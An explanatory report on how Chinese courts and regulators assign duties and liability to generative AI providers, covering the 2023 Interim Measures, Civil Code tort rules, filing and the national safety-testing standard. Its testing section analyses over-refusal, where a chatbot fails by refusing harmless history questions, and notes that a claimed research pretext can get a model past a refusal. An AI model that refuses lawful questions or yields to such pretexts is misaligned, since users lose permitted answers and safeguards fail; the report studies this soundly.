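# What Chinese courts and regulators require of generative AI providers for their outputs

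## Who sets the duties, and how liability works in Chinese law

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) services, such as chatbots and image generators, produce text, images, audio or video in response to a user's request. The provider is the company that offers such a service to the public, whether it trained the underlying model or uses someone else's. Before launch and while the service runs, Chinese regulators require the provider to do things such as test the model, filter its outputs, label AI-made content and handle complaints. If someone claims that an output harmed them, courts decide whether the provider is liable. No single statute combines these regulatory duties with the rules on liability. A provider's duties come from ministry rules, technical standards, a Civil Code that legislators adopted in 2020 without chatbots in mind, and a growing number of judgments.

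### The regulators and the standards committee

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of online content and generative AI, and it usually issues rules jointly with other government bodies. It issued the 2023 Interim Measures, the first binding rules anywhere written specifically for generative AI, with six other bodies, which oversee economic planning, education, science, industry, policing and broadcasting.

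Measures of this kind rank low in the legal order. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, the State Council (the central government) issues administrative regulations under them, and ministries issue measures under both. Ministries can issue measures within months, while a law can spend several years in the legislature. The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April 2023, closed the comment period on 10 May, and issued the final text on 13 July. The measures took effect on 15 August.

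Measures set out duties in general terms. National Technical Committee 260, the cybersecurity standards body, does much of the work of defining what they require in practice, such as what counts as an adequate safety test. In February 2024 it published basic security requirements for generative AI services, covering training data, models and the assessment a provider carries out. A technical document like this ranks below any law or measure, but regulators refer to it when they assess a service, so a company that wants to launch one can hardly ignore it. The committee also tries out rules in voluntary form first. It issued guidelines on labelling AI content in August 2023, and regulators followed with a draft mandatory standard in September 2024.

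### The courts, and how much a judgment counts

Three internet courts, in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, specialise in online disputes. Hangzhou's opened in 2017 and the other two in 2018. They have issued many of the best-known rulings on generative AI, but they rank lower than that prominence may suggest. The Beijing Internet Court has the standing of a district court, according to its 2026 budget document. It hears nine types of case arising in Beijing at first instance, including disputes over online privacy, personal information, data and virtual property. A losing party can appeal to a higher court.

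China has no doctrine of binding precedent. Judges decide under statutes, and a ruling by the Guangzhou court does not oblige a judge in Hangzhou, or the next judge in Guangzhou, to rule the same way. Earlier judgments still carry weight, but some carry more than others. Courts publicise some of their decisions as "typical cases" to show other judges and companies what they regard as a good answer, but this adds no legal force. For example, *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in an employment case, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled against a company that had dismissed a worker it said AI could replace, and called its own judgment an "exemplary case" that could guide later rulings. The Supreme People's Court also runs a national database of vetted cases for judges to consult. The "guiding cases" it selects carry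 the most weight, and lower courts are supposed to take them into account in cases with similar facts.

The Supreme People's Court also writes general rules, which differ in force too. A judicial interpretation binds lower courts, and a judge can cite it as the basis of a decision. One example is the 19-article interpretation on harm to personal rights through information networks, which took effect in October 2014, according to China Justice Observer. The court's Opinions of September 2026 rank lower. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an account of the drafting in the court system's own newspaper, People's Court Daily, quotes a member of the court's adjudication committee who called the Opinions a "normative document". The court also numbered them in its series for general documents, not its series for judicial interpretations. Lower-court judges still have good reason to follow the Opinions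 in practice, since they set out how the country's highest court reads the statutes.

The drafters deliberately left some questions open, including whether AI output can be copyrighted and when training on other people's data is fair use. According to People's Court Daily, they plan to guide lower courts on these points through reference cases and written answers to judges' questions until a settled rule is possible. So individual judgments will continue to matter more than their formal status suggests.

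### What the Civil Code provides

A person who sues over an output normally relies on the tort rules in the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020), in force since January 2021. Under the default rule in Article 1165, someone who infringes another person's civil rights through fault is liable, and the person suing normally has to prove the fault. This changes only if a specific legal provision presumes fault, so that the defendant has to disprove it, or imposes liability regardless of fault, as Article 1166 allows. Product liability applies regardless of fault, so under Article 1202 a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product, however careful it was.

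Articles 1194 to 1197 apply these ideas to the internet. Article 1194 sets the general rule that users and network service providers are liable when they infringe someone's rights online. The other three cover a provider whose service someone else misuses.

If a forum user falsely writes that a named dentist, Ms Li, has a conviction for fraud, the user is liable for defaming her. The forum only stored the post, and it can avoid liability by following the notice-and-takedown rule in Article 1195. Once Li sends it a notice with proof of her identity and preliminary evidence that the post is false, the forum must pass the notice to the user and take "necessary measures" in time, such as deleting the post or blocking access to it. If it takes no action for three weeks, it becomes jointly and severally liable with the user for the harm that the delay added, meaning that Li can collect full compensation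 for that harm from either of them.

Under Article 1196, the user can reply by sending the forum a declaration that the post infringes nobody's rights, along with his evidence and real identity. The forum forwards this to Li and tells her that she can complain to the authorities or sue. If it doesn't hear within a reasonable time that she has done either, it has to lift the block. Li is liable for any damage that a mistaken notice causes. The forum relays messages and acts on preliminary evidence, but it doesn't have to work out whether Li is a fraudster. If the dispute continues, a court decides who is right.

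Article 1197 limits this protection. A service that knew or should have known of the infringement and did nothing is liable together with the user, even if it received no notice, and its liability is not limited to the harm caused by delay. Lawyers call this the red-flag rule because it covers infringements too obvious for a service to overlook. The 2014 interpretation lists factors for deciding what a service should have known, including whether it recommended or edited the material and how obvious the infringement was. For example, if the forum's editors had pinned the accusation against Li to the front page, they would struggle to claim they did not know about it.

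### Why a chatbot fits these rules badly

Now suppose nobody posts anything. A prospective patient asks a chatbot who Ms Li is, and it answers that she was convicted of fraud.

Articles 1195 and 1197 both presuppose a network user who commits a wrong, but here the patient only asked an innocent question. The provider has no wrongdoer to forward Li's notice to, receive a declaration from, or share liability with. Deleting the sentence achieves little, because it sits in one private conversation and the model may produce the same accusation in different words for the next person who asks. To protect Li, the provider has to stop the model from generating the claim, perhaps by blocking prompts that contain her name. A crude block will also suppress true statements about her and about other people called Li. She may not find out about the accusation at all, since she cannot search other people's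 chats as she could search a forum.

The red-flag rule is hard to apply to a chatbot's answers. A forum's staff can review a post that has been on their servers for a week, but a chatbot's answer does not exist until the model generates it. "Should have known" can therefore hardly refer to that particular answer. At most, it can refer to a kind of error that the provider had reason to expect.

Li's lawyer could argue instead that the provider is itself the infringer under Article 1194, since its own system composed the words. This describes the facts better, but makes fault hard to find because no employee wrote, approved or knew of the sentence. The court has to decide what precautions the provider should have taken in general, which is its duty of care, and whether it took them. The outcome depends almost entirely on how high the court sets that duty. A very low duty would leave Li to bear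 the loss although she did nothing. But if the duty is so high that any false answer proves carelessness, the court has in effect introduced liability without fault, which the Code allows only in cases that a law names. Under Article 1202, Li would not have to prove fault, but she would have to persuade the court that a chatbot's answer is a product and that the error is a defect.

The notice rule fits better when a user is to blame. If someone instructs the chatbot to invent a news story about Li's conviction and then spreads it, the user is the wrongdoer and the provider is more like the forum. According to People's Court Daily, the reasoning behind the 2026 Opinions was that infringement through generative AI is close enough to older forms of online infringement to justify applying the notice rule by analogy. The court's adjudication committee did not rule out Article 1197 either. The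 analogy is convincing when the user is malicious but much weaker when the user asks an innocent question, because the notice rule protects companies that carry other people's words, and here the provider's own system produced them.

### Administrative, civil and criminal liability

All of this concerns civil liability, which is owed to the injured person by whoever harmed her. The usual remedies are an order to stop, an apology and damages. For harm to personal rights such as reputation, Article 1182 of the Code bases damages on the victim's loss or the infringer's gain. If neither can be established and the parties fail to agree on an amount, the court can set one. Damages for distress are available only if the distress is serious.

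A provider's administrative liability is to the state. A regulator can order corrections, issue fines or take a service offline when a provider breaks a rule, without identifying a victim or proving harm. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's monthly digest, reports that in the first phase of a CAC campaign against abuses of AI applications, the regulator had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of unlawful information by July 2026.

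Criminal liability requires an offence under the Criminal Law and can lead to imprisonment. The user who defames Li commits a crime only if the circumstances are serious. Companies can also be criminally liable, and an administrative matter can become a criminal one. Under Article 286-1, a network service provider commits an offence if it neglects its legal security duties and then defies a regulator's order to correct the failure, and this causes, for example, unlawful information to spread widely.

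The same act can trigger all three kinds of liability, and under Article 187 of the Civil Code, a fine or prison sentence does not release anyone from paying the victim. Regulation also influences civil liability, because a judge deciding what a careful provider would have done will naturally look at what regulators already require of providers. But breaching a ministry rule does not automatically amount to fault under Article 1165.

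### More cases, and still no general AI law

Officials and reporters agree that AI cases are rising fast, but firm numbers are too scarce to establish the rate of growth. In September 2025 Zhao Changxin, vice-president of the Beijing Internet Court, described them as "growing rapidly". The only figure in China Daily's account, *AI-related court cases surge in Beijing* (2025), is the court's total of more than 245,000 concluded cases of every kind since 2018. A year later ITBear's *北京互联网法院八周年* (2026), an article on the court's eighth anniversary, again reported a surge. The nearest national statistic, reported by Cao (2026) in *China’s supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*, is that courts concluded 908 disputes over data ownership and transactions in 2025, up 25.6% on the year before. Some of those may involve AI, but disputes over who owns a dataset are very different from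 claims over what a chatbot says, such as defamation.

The Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), which introduced the Opinions, acknowledged that China had not yet enacted a general AI law and described the Court's approach as making full use of existing statutes. The closest provision in national law is Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. Its first paragraph, as translated in Cowhig's *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (2026), commits the state to supporting AI research and infrastructure and to strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. An injured person could not base a claim on this paragraph because it is a statement of policy.

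A general AI law has been on the government's agenda since at least 2023, when the State Council put one in its legislative plan. The 2026 plan, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), came out on 11 May. In its preface, the State Council promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". But none of the 14 draft laws it planned to submit to the legislature that year is an AI law, nor is any of the bills it listed as in preparation. An AI law could still be added under a catch-all item for projects that the Communist Party's Central Committee may assign. Two other entries could affect providers sooner: a revision of the rules on internet information services, which the CAC is drafting with two ministries, and an amendment to the Product Quality Law.

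The promises have since become more specific, but no text has followed. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, told reporters that China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with separate rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. The legislature's Standing Committee closed its session three days later. The committee ratified an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and adopted laws on subjects from corruption to Antarctica, but no general law on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

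## The 2023 Interim Measures

China has no general AI law, and the Interim Measures are the closest thing it has to a single list of a provider's duties. AGORA, a database of AI laws, provides an English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The text has 24 short articles, several of which only encourage innovation or assign work to ministries. The CAC published a draft in April 2023, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. In the three months between the draft and the final text, regulators relaxed many duties and tightened a few.

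### Who counts as a provider

Article 2 covers services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A bank whose staff draft memos with a chatbot therefore has no duties under the measures, but it becomes a provider if it puts the same chatbot on its website for customers. The draft measures had no such exemption. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) wrote in *平衡与发展*, an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, that the exemption eased the worries of many companies that wanted to use generative AI internally.

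Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that uses the technology to offer generative AI services, including through a programmable interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. A travel company that builds a trip-planning chatbot on Alibaba's Qwen model, for example, has to deal with illegal outputs and complaints like any other provider. It cannot retrain Qwen, so it would have to rely on its contract with Alibaba to have that done. Alibaba may also be a provider, since it supplies the model through an API, but the measures do not divide the duties between the two companies.

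The two companies do follow different procedures before launch. According to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, an app that directly calls a model already on file registers with the local cyberspace office, while other services file with the CAC. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps had registered. Registrations are now growing faster than filings, with 224 new registrations and 133 new filings in September and October. An app must show the name and the filing or registration number of the model it uses, prominently or on its product page.

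Under Article 20, which the CAC added after the draft, the CAC notifies other bodies to take "technical measures" against services from outside the mainland that break Chinese rules. Duan and colleagues expect these measures to include blocking the site or app. Regulators can act more easily against a Chinese company that embeds a foreign model in its own product, because the company is itself a provider they can penalise directly. The South China Morning Post's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access* reports that authorities punished several website operators in the first half of 2024 for offering services such as ChatGPT without authorisation. One was a Chongqing studio with more than ten websites. According to Tech Edition, regulators ordered it to disable ChatGPT immediately because it had not undergone a safety assessment.

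Article 23 requires foreign investors to follow the ordinary investment rules. When the measures came out, Duan and colleagues found no licence requirement or ownership limit specific to generative AI. Limits could still apply if the service fell into a restricted sector, such as value-added telecoms.

### Banned content and the duty to be accurate

Article 4 requires both providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of civic values, and not to generate content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations. The article's examples include incitement to subversion or separatism, harm to national security or the nation's image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". The draft also banned all false information and anything that might upset the economic or social order, even if no other law prohibited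 it.

Article 4 also requires providers to take effective measures against discrimination at every stage, from choosing training data to running the service, and to respect intellectual property and trade secrets.

The biggest change concerned truthfulness. Under the draft, generated content "shall be true and accurate". No provider could have complied, because every language model sometimes hallucinates, presenting a false statement as fact. The final text instead requires providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to improve the accuracy and reliability of outputs. A wrong date for a battle, for example, does not by itself put a chatbot's provider in breach. A regulator has to look at what the provider did to reduce such errors, and could reasonably expect more of a medical chatbot than of a story generator. Duan and colleagues attribute this and similar changes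 to industry comments about what the technology could do.

The rule on false statements about people is stricter than the accuracy rule. The draft told providers to "prevent" damage to people's reputation, likeness and privacy, but under the final Article 4 they "must not" infringe these rights. So if a chatbot invents a fraud conviction for Ms Li, the dentist in the earlier example, a regulator could treat the answer as a breach of the rule on reputation, even if the provider had worked hard on accuracy in general.

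### Responsibility as a "producer"

Article 9 makes providers responsible as "producers of online information content". Earlier Chinese rules distinguished between those who make content and those who carry it. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) traces this distinction through the 2020 provisions on online content, which deal with producers, platforms and users in separate chapters. Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and similar techniques, followed in 2022 and gave AI services duties much like a platform's. The Interim Measures were the first Chinese rules to treat AI providers as producers. They also kept the platform's duties to remove illegal content and handle complaints, so a regulator can treat the chatbot's provider as both the author of the accusation against Li and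 the platform that hosts it.

Some Chinese scholars consider this double burden too heavy and point out that older rules separated the two roles. Zou and Zhang defend it, arguing that a provider's training and fine-tuning directly affect what the model generates. That seems right for the patient who innocently asks about Li, but it is less convincing when a user works hard to get around a provider's safeguards, since the user then contributes much more to the result.

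The article does not give Li a claim for compensation. As Zou and Zhang observe, the measures contain no rules on damages or the burden of proof, and regulators enforce them through administrative penalties. Li still has to sue under the Civil Code, although the Guangzhou Internet Court, in its Ultraman judgment, treated a breach of the measures as evidence of fault.

Article 9 also requires providers to sign a service agreement with each registered user that sets out both sides' rights and obligations. The agreement matters if the provider later wants to restrict the user's account.

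### Stopping, correcting and reporting

Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it and remove it, then correct the problem through measures "such as model optimization training", and report to the authorities. A filter on Li's name may stop the accusation within hours, while further training is meant to correct the model itself so that it is less likely to produce the accusation. The words "such as" suggest that a provider may choose another method of correction, but the Interim Measures do not specify whether a better filter would be enough.

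Under the draft, once a provider found non-compliant content or a user reported it, the provider had three months to prevent the model from generating it again, through further training or similar methods. Non-compliant content included ordinary factual errors. Three months may be enough to retrain a model, but training cannot guarantee that the model will never repeat a mistake in different wording. The final text sets no deadline for correction, no longer requires providers to rule out a repeat, and applies only to illegal content. Duan and colleagues describe the three-month limit as widely disputed and say its removal leaves providers some flexibility.

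They also present the new article as a lighter duty overall, which is only partly true. Unlike the draft, the final text requires providers to report illegal outputs to the authorities, with no exception for minor cases.

The rules on misuse changed in a similar way. Under the draft, a provider had to suspend or terminate service to a user who broke the law or violated business ethics or "social virtue", for instance by creating spam. The final Article 14 covers only illegal activities and lets the provider begin with a warning or limit some functions, but the provider must also keep records and report the user. Zou and Zhang criticise the lack of an appeal procedure for users whom a provider wrongly cuts off.

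### Complaints

Article 15 requires every provider to set up a complaints system that is easy to find and use. The provider has to publish its process for handling complaints and its response times. It also has to deal with each complaint promptly and tell the person the outcome. The article sets no fixed time limit, so each provider in effect sets its own and has to keep to it.

The draft referred to complaints from users, but the final version of Article 15 refers to "the public". This matters to someone like Li, who may never have used the chatbot whose output accuses her. She can complain without the identity documents and preliminary evidence that a notice under Article 1195 of the Civil Code requires. But Article 15 does not make the provider liable to her if it ignores the complaint, so it would be safer for her to send one that also meets the Code's requirements. Under Article 18,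 users can also complain directly to the authorities.

### Data, minors and labels

The CAC made several other changes to the draft, most of them in providers' favour.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of training data (Article 7) | Ensure that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Identity of users (Article 9 of the draft) | Require real identity information | No rule |
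| Over-reliance and addiction (Article 10) | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Users' inputs (Article 11) | No profiling of users and no sharing of their inputs, unless another law allows it | No unnecessary collection of personal information and no illegal storage or sharing |
| Information about the model (Article 19) | On request, give regulators information that could affect users' trust or choices | Explain training data and algorithms during inspections |

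Although the Interim Measures dropped the identity rule, the Cybersecurity Law separately requires real identity information from users of services such as instant messaging and online publishing, and it may cover chatbots with similar functions. Duan and colleagues suggest that the drafters saw less need for the rule because chatbots mainly converse with users and do not publish their output, and because companies that sell API access would have great difficulty checking the identities of end users.

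Besides its duty to minors, a provider must state who its service is for and what it is suitable for. Adults lost their protection against over-reliance for three years, until rules on companion chatbots partly restored it. Those rules have been in force since 15 July 2026 and require a provider that notices signs of dependence in a user to remind the user that they are talking to an AI, according to 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026).

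Article 7 also requires providers to use data and base models from lawful sources, and to have consent or another legal ground for using personal information in the training data. If people label the data by hand, Article 8 requires the provider to write clear rules for them, train them and spot-check their work. Article 12 requires providers to mark generated images, video and similar content as the 2022 deep synthesis rules prescribe. More detailed labelling rules followed in 2025.

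### Security assessment and filing

Under the draft, every provider had to submit a security assessment to the CAC before offering a service to the public. Under Article 17 of the final text, only providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The phrase, taken from older internet rules, refers to services through which people can form opinions or organise. Zou and Zhang note that the providers it covered under the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms were typically the larger social media platforms. Those rules require a provider to file details such as the type of algorithm, its uses and a self-assessment, and to report changes within ten days.

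A chatbot that answers one person at a time seems less suited to mobilising a crowd than a social network, so a narrow reading of Article 17 would exempt many providers. The filing figures suggest that few providers rely on that reading. The South China Morning Post describes the measures as requiring authorities to screen and register all AI services before release, which is closer to the draft than to the final wording but may describe practice fairly. A company unsure whether its chatbot can influence public opinion has good reason to file, since it otherwise risks an order to shut the chatbot down.

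### Penalties

The measures contain few penalties of their own. Article 21 refers regulators to the Cybersecurity Law and to laws on data security, personal information and scientific progress. If these laws don't cover a violation, a regulator can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The CAC removed the draft's fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

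The fines in the Cybersecurity Law are much larger, and the legislature extended them in an amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the new scale in Article 69, which applies to network operators that fail to stop or delete prohibited information, keep records of it or report it.

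| Seriousness | Fine for the company | Fine for responsible staff | Other sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breach | 50,000–500,000 yuan (optional) | None | Warning, public criticism and an order to correct |
| Serious breach, or refusal to correct | 500,000–2 million yuan | 50,000–200,000 yuan | Regulators may suspend the business, close the site or app, or revoke licences |
| Exceptionally severe effects | 2–10 million yuan | 200,000–1 million yuan | Regulators must order suspension, closure or loss of licences |

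Ten million yuan is about US$1.5 million, a small sum for a company like Alibaba or ByteDance. Losing the app would do far more damage, and the personal fines also give managers a reason to be careful. The amendment also raised the penalties for poor security. According to the Library of Congress's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026), the maximum for an ordinary network operator rose from 100,000 to 2 million yuan for failures with grave consequences, such as a large-scale data leak. The higher maximum could apply to a provider that exposes its users' conversations.

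Article 69 fits chatbots imperfectly. One of the duties it enforces, in Article 49, concerns information "published by their users", and a chatbot's answer is not published by a user in any ordinary sense. The other, in Article 52, is easier to apply because it requires an operator to stop transmitting prohibited information when a regulator orders it to, whoever wrote the information, so a provider is most clearly exposed to these fines if it ignores such an order.

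Regulators have used the Cybersecurity Law against chatbots with little apparent difficulty. In December 2025, before the new fines applied, the internet regulator in Chongqing acted against an AI platform whose chat function had generated prohibited material. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) reports that the regulator cited both the law and the Interim Measures, issued a warning and set a deadline for fixing the problems. In April 2026, the CAC relied on the same two texts and the labelling rules to penalise the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI for failing to label AI content properly, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026).

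Fines are less common than warnings or summonses. Across all online services, local cyberspace offices summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks in 2025, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). There is no separate count for generative AI, but the Chongqing case fits the pattern. Article 73 of the amended law also allows regulators to reduce or waive a penalty on the grounds in China's general law on administrative penalties.

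### Vague duties and wide discretion

Zou and Zhang argue that the measures state many duties so broadly that providers and officials will struggle to apply them. Their examples include the "accuracy and reliability" of outputs and the complaints system. They also object that the measures impose the same duties on a company that trains a large model and one that builds an app on it.

The vagueness matters most in the list of banned content. An accurate answer about unemployment or a past famine could arguably "harm the nation's image" or undermine "social stability", and its truth would be no defence, because the list covers much more than falsehoods. The same official decides whether an answer is banned and can order the provider to change its model or, in serious cases, suspend the service. No article penalises a provider for refusing to answer a lawful question. A company is therefore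 safest blocking more than the law requires, and its users have no procedure for challenging that.

Defenders of the measures reply that the broad wording was deliberate and mostly helps providers. Duan and colleagues say that it leaves ministries and standards bodies room to write more detailed rules for particular sectors and risks. Zou and Zhang explain that the measures are called "interim" because Chinese regulators often test an approach in temporary rules before they commit to it in a higher-ranking law. They also cite Wang Liming, a prominent law professor, who considers technological backwardness the greatest danger that China faces from generative AI. On this view, precise duties in 2023 would have risked holding back an industry that regulators did not yet understand.

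The reply works well for accuracy and retraining, where the draft's precise rules were nearly impossible to follow and the vaguer ones require less. It works badly for banned content. The final text limits the list to what laws and administrative regulations already prohibit, but a provider looking for a definition in Article 13 of the Cybersecurity Law will find nearly the same list, including harm to the nation's "reputation, or interests". It is also unclear how a broad ban on harming the country's image helps the industry develop.

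Zou and Zhang propose a safe harbour that would exempt providers from liability if they had taken specified precautions, much as American copyright law protects websites that follow its notice-and-takedown rules. They also propose closer supervision of public-facing apps and more freedom for developers of base models to experiment. Either change would give companies more certainty, but a safe harbour would help with banned content only if regulators defined the precautions and accepted that some prohibited answers would still get through.

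### Still in force in late 2026

The Interim Measures have been in force for more than three years, and the CAC's filing notice of November 2026 still cites them as its legal basis. Rather than replacing them, regulators have added the labelling rules, the companion chatbot rules and a national safety standard for generative AI services. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

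The next change may come from the revision of the general rules on internet information services, which date from 2000. The CAC published a new draft on 3 July 2026 and took comments until 2 August. The revised rules would outrank the Interim Measures because they are an administrative regulation. 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), a state television report, says that the draft requires a security assessment for any internet information service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and creates a blacklist through which regulators could restrict serious offenders or ban them from the business. According to a summary in the business newspaper Yicai (2026), a new section on AI services would require labels on AI-generated content, bar companies from forcing users to use AI features, and strengthen the response to major AI safety risks.

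## Filtering and testing before launch

Articles 4, 14 and 17 of the Interim Measures cover banned content, its removal, and filing, but do not set a passing standard. Every language model will eventually produce a banned answer, so regulators must decide how many to allow if they want any service to launch.

For this they use a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which CSET translated in 2026. It was developed from TC260-003, the security requirements that the standards committee published in February 2024. Like TC260-003, it is not binding in itself ("GB/T" marks a recommended standard), but its introduction lists filing among its uses. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

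### One chatbot's route to a filing number

A Chinese company that has trained its own language model and wants to offer a chatbot to the public needs two filings, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers. One is the algorithm filing that China introduced in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, and the other is specific to generative AI. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024. The lawyers described the algorithm filing as largely a formality and the generative AI filing as much harder, because officials test the model themselves.

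The Guangzhou government sets out the steps for filing a large model in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, its guide for local companies. The company first obtains a form from the provincial cyberspace office, then assesses its own model and writes a safety report. It submits the report together with its service agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It also gives officials test accounts with its moderation filters on and others with the filters off, so they can see what the model produces without them.

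Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the CAC in Beijing, which repeats both checks and either issues a filing number or makes the company start over. Otherwise, they tell the company what to change, and it applies again. A company that only has to register an app locally does not need to submit a safety report.

This process takes months. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), Beijing officials said at a February press conference that one-to-one guidance had cut the city's average filing time from four months to two. Beijing had 216 filed models by then, more than any other place in China. Companies elsewhere may wait longer. In 2024, one of Bit Wise's lawyers said that the CAC was struggling with the volume of applications and was considering limiting full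 tests to high-risk models.

Scholars disagree about whether to call this a registration or a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, has written that many AI firms now merely register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, has found that regulators treat filing more like licensing, because they withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. The timing supports Sheehan's view. Under the 2022 rules, a company filed its algorithm within ten working days of starting the service, as it would with a register, but a new chatbot needs approval before launch. Bit Wise heard of companies fine-tuning their models over several rounds until officials were content. One lawyer said that it isn't really possible to fail, since a company can always adjust its model and try again, but a start-up could run out of money before it gets approval.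 The government publishes only the successful filings, so nobody outside it knows how many companies gave up.

### The standard's risks and thresholds

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of the Core Socialist Values, ranging from subversion and separatism to pornography. Nine are types of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are harms to individuals, including defamation and breaches of privacy. The last two, seriously inaccurate answers and useless ones, matter mainly for services with higher safety needs, such as medical information.

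Filtering starts with the training data. Before the company collects text from a website or dataset, it must check a sample, and it can't collect from the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that covers all the risks except the last two. It checks again after collection, then filters everything that remains. To confirm that the filtering worked, someone reads at least 4,000 items, and 96% of them must be acceptable. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that must be acceptable.

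The company also needs a library of keywords and three banks of test questions.

| Tool | Minimum size | Update at least | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | Weekly | None |
| Questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | Monthly | 90% of answers free of the listed risks, in samples of at least 1,000 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly | At least 95% refused, in a sample of at least 300 |
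| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Monthly | At most 5% refused, in a sample of at least 300 |

The company runs the 90% test twice, once with people judging the answers and once with software, and has to pass both times. The test applies to the model's original output, before any filtering, so the company has to train the model to avoid banned content and cannot rely on a keyword filter to pass. The keywords help to clean the training data and screen users' prompts. A court can also order a company to block prompts, as the Guangzhou Internet Court did in its Ultraman judgment.

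The requirements are strictest for political content and discrimination. The keyword library must contain at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group and 100 for each type of discrimination, but none for the other 14 risks. Those 14 also require only 20 test questions each, compared with 50 for each of the first 17. A company could meet the standard with 20 questions about defamation, which would be unlikely to include one about a particular person such as Ms Li, the dentist whom a chatbot falsely accused of fraud.

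### How a chatbot can fail by refusing too much

The Interim Measures set no penalty for refusing lawful questions, and the standard partly makes up for this. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and it must answer all others. The questions it should answer have to cover the subjects that a cautious developer would be most tempted to block entirely, including China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

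Suppose the Guangzhou company tests its chatbot on the minimum samples. Human reviewers accept 930 of 1,000 answers and the software accepts 940, both above the required 90%. The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%), above the required 285. It also refuses 12 of the 300 questions it should answer (4%), below the limit of 15, so it passes.

The company then worries about the 12 dangerous questions that the model answered, and retrains it to be more cautious. The new version refuses 298 of the 300 dangerous questions, and reviewers now accept 965 of the 1,000 answers. But it also refuses 24 harmless questions, or 8%, such as which ethnic groups live in Yunnan or how the Qing dynasty fell. The chatbot fails despite its better scores elsewhere, because the standard requires every result to meet its threshold.

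Chance also affects the results with samples this small. A model that refuses 4% of harmless questions on average would refuse more than 15 out of 300 in about one sample in seven.

The 90% mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, but the questions all probe the listed risks, so the rate in ordinary conversations should be much lower. A passing score does not make any of those bad answers lawful. If the chatbot calls Li a fraudster the day after it receives its filing number, the provider is still subject to Article 4 and to her claim under the Civil Code.

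### How demanding the tests are in practice

The company writes its own test questions and marks the answers. It may hire an outside tester, but *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise on the 2024 draft, reports that almost nobody had done so. According to the same article, the tests consist of single questions and answers. The standard does not require red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to trick a model into breaking its rules. A model could decline a direct question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests and then discuss them with a user who claimed to be researching foreign misinformation, without affecting its score. Providers do have to monitor prompts for adversarial attacks once the service is running, and a separate 2024 standard on machine learning covers robustness to such attacks.

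Letting companies choose the test questions also weakens the limit on refusals. A company has to include history among the questions its model should answer, but it can ask about emperors and leave out the events of 1989. The 5% limit therefore protects users from refusals on uncontroversial subjects much more than on politically sensitive ones.

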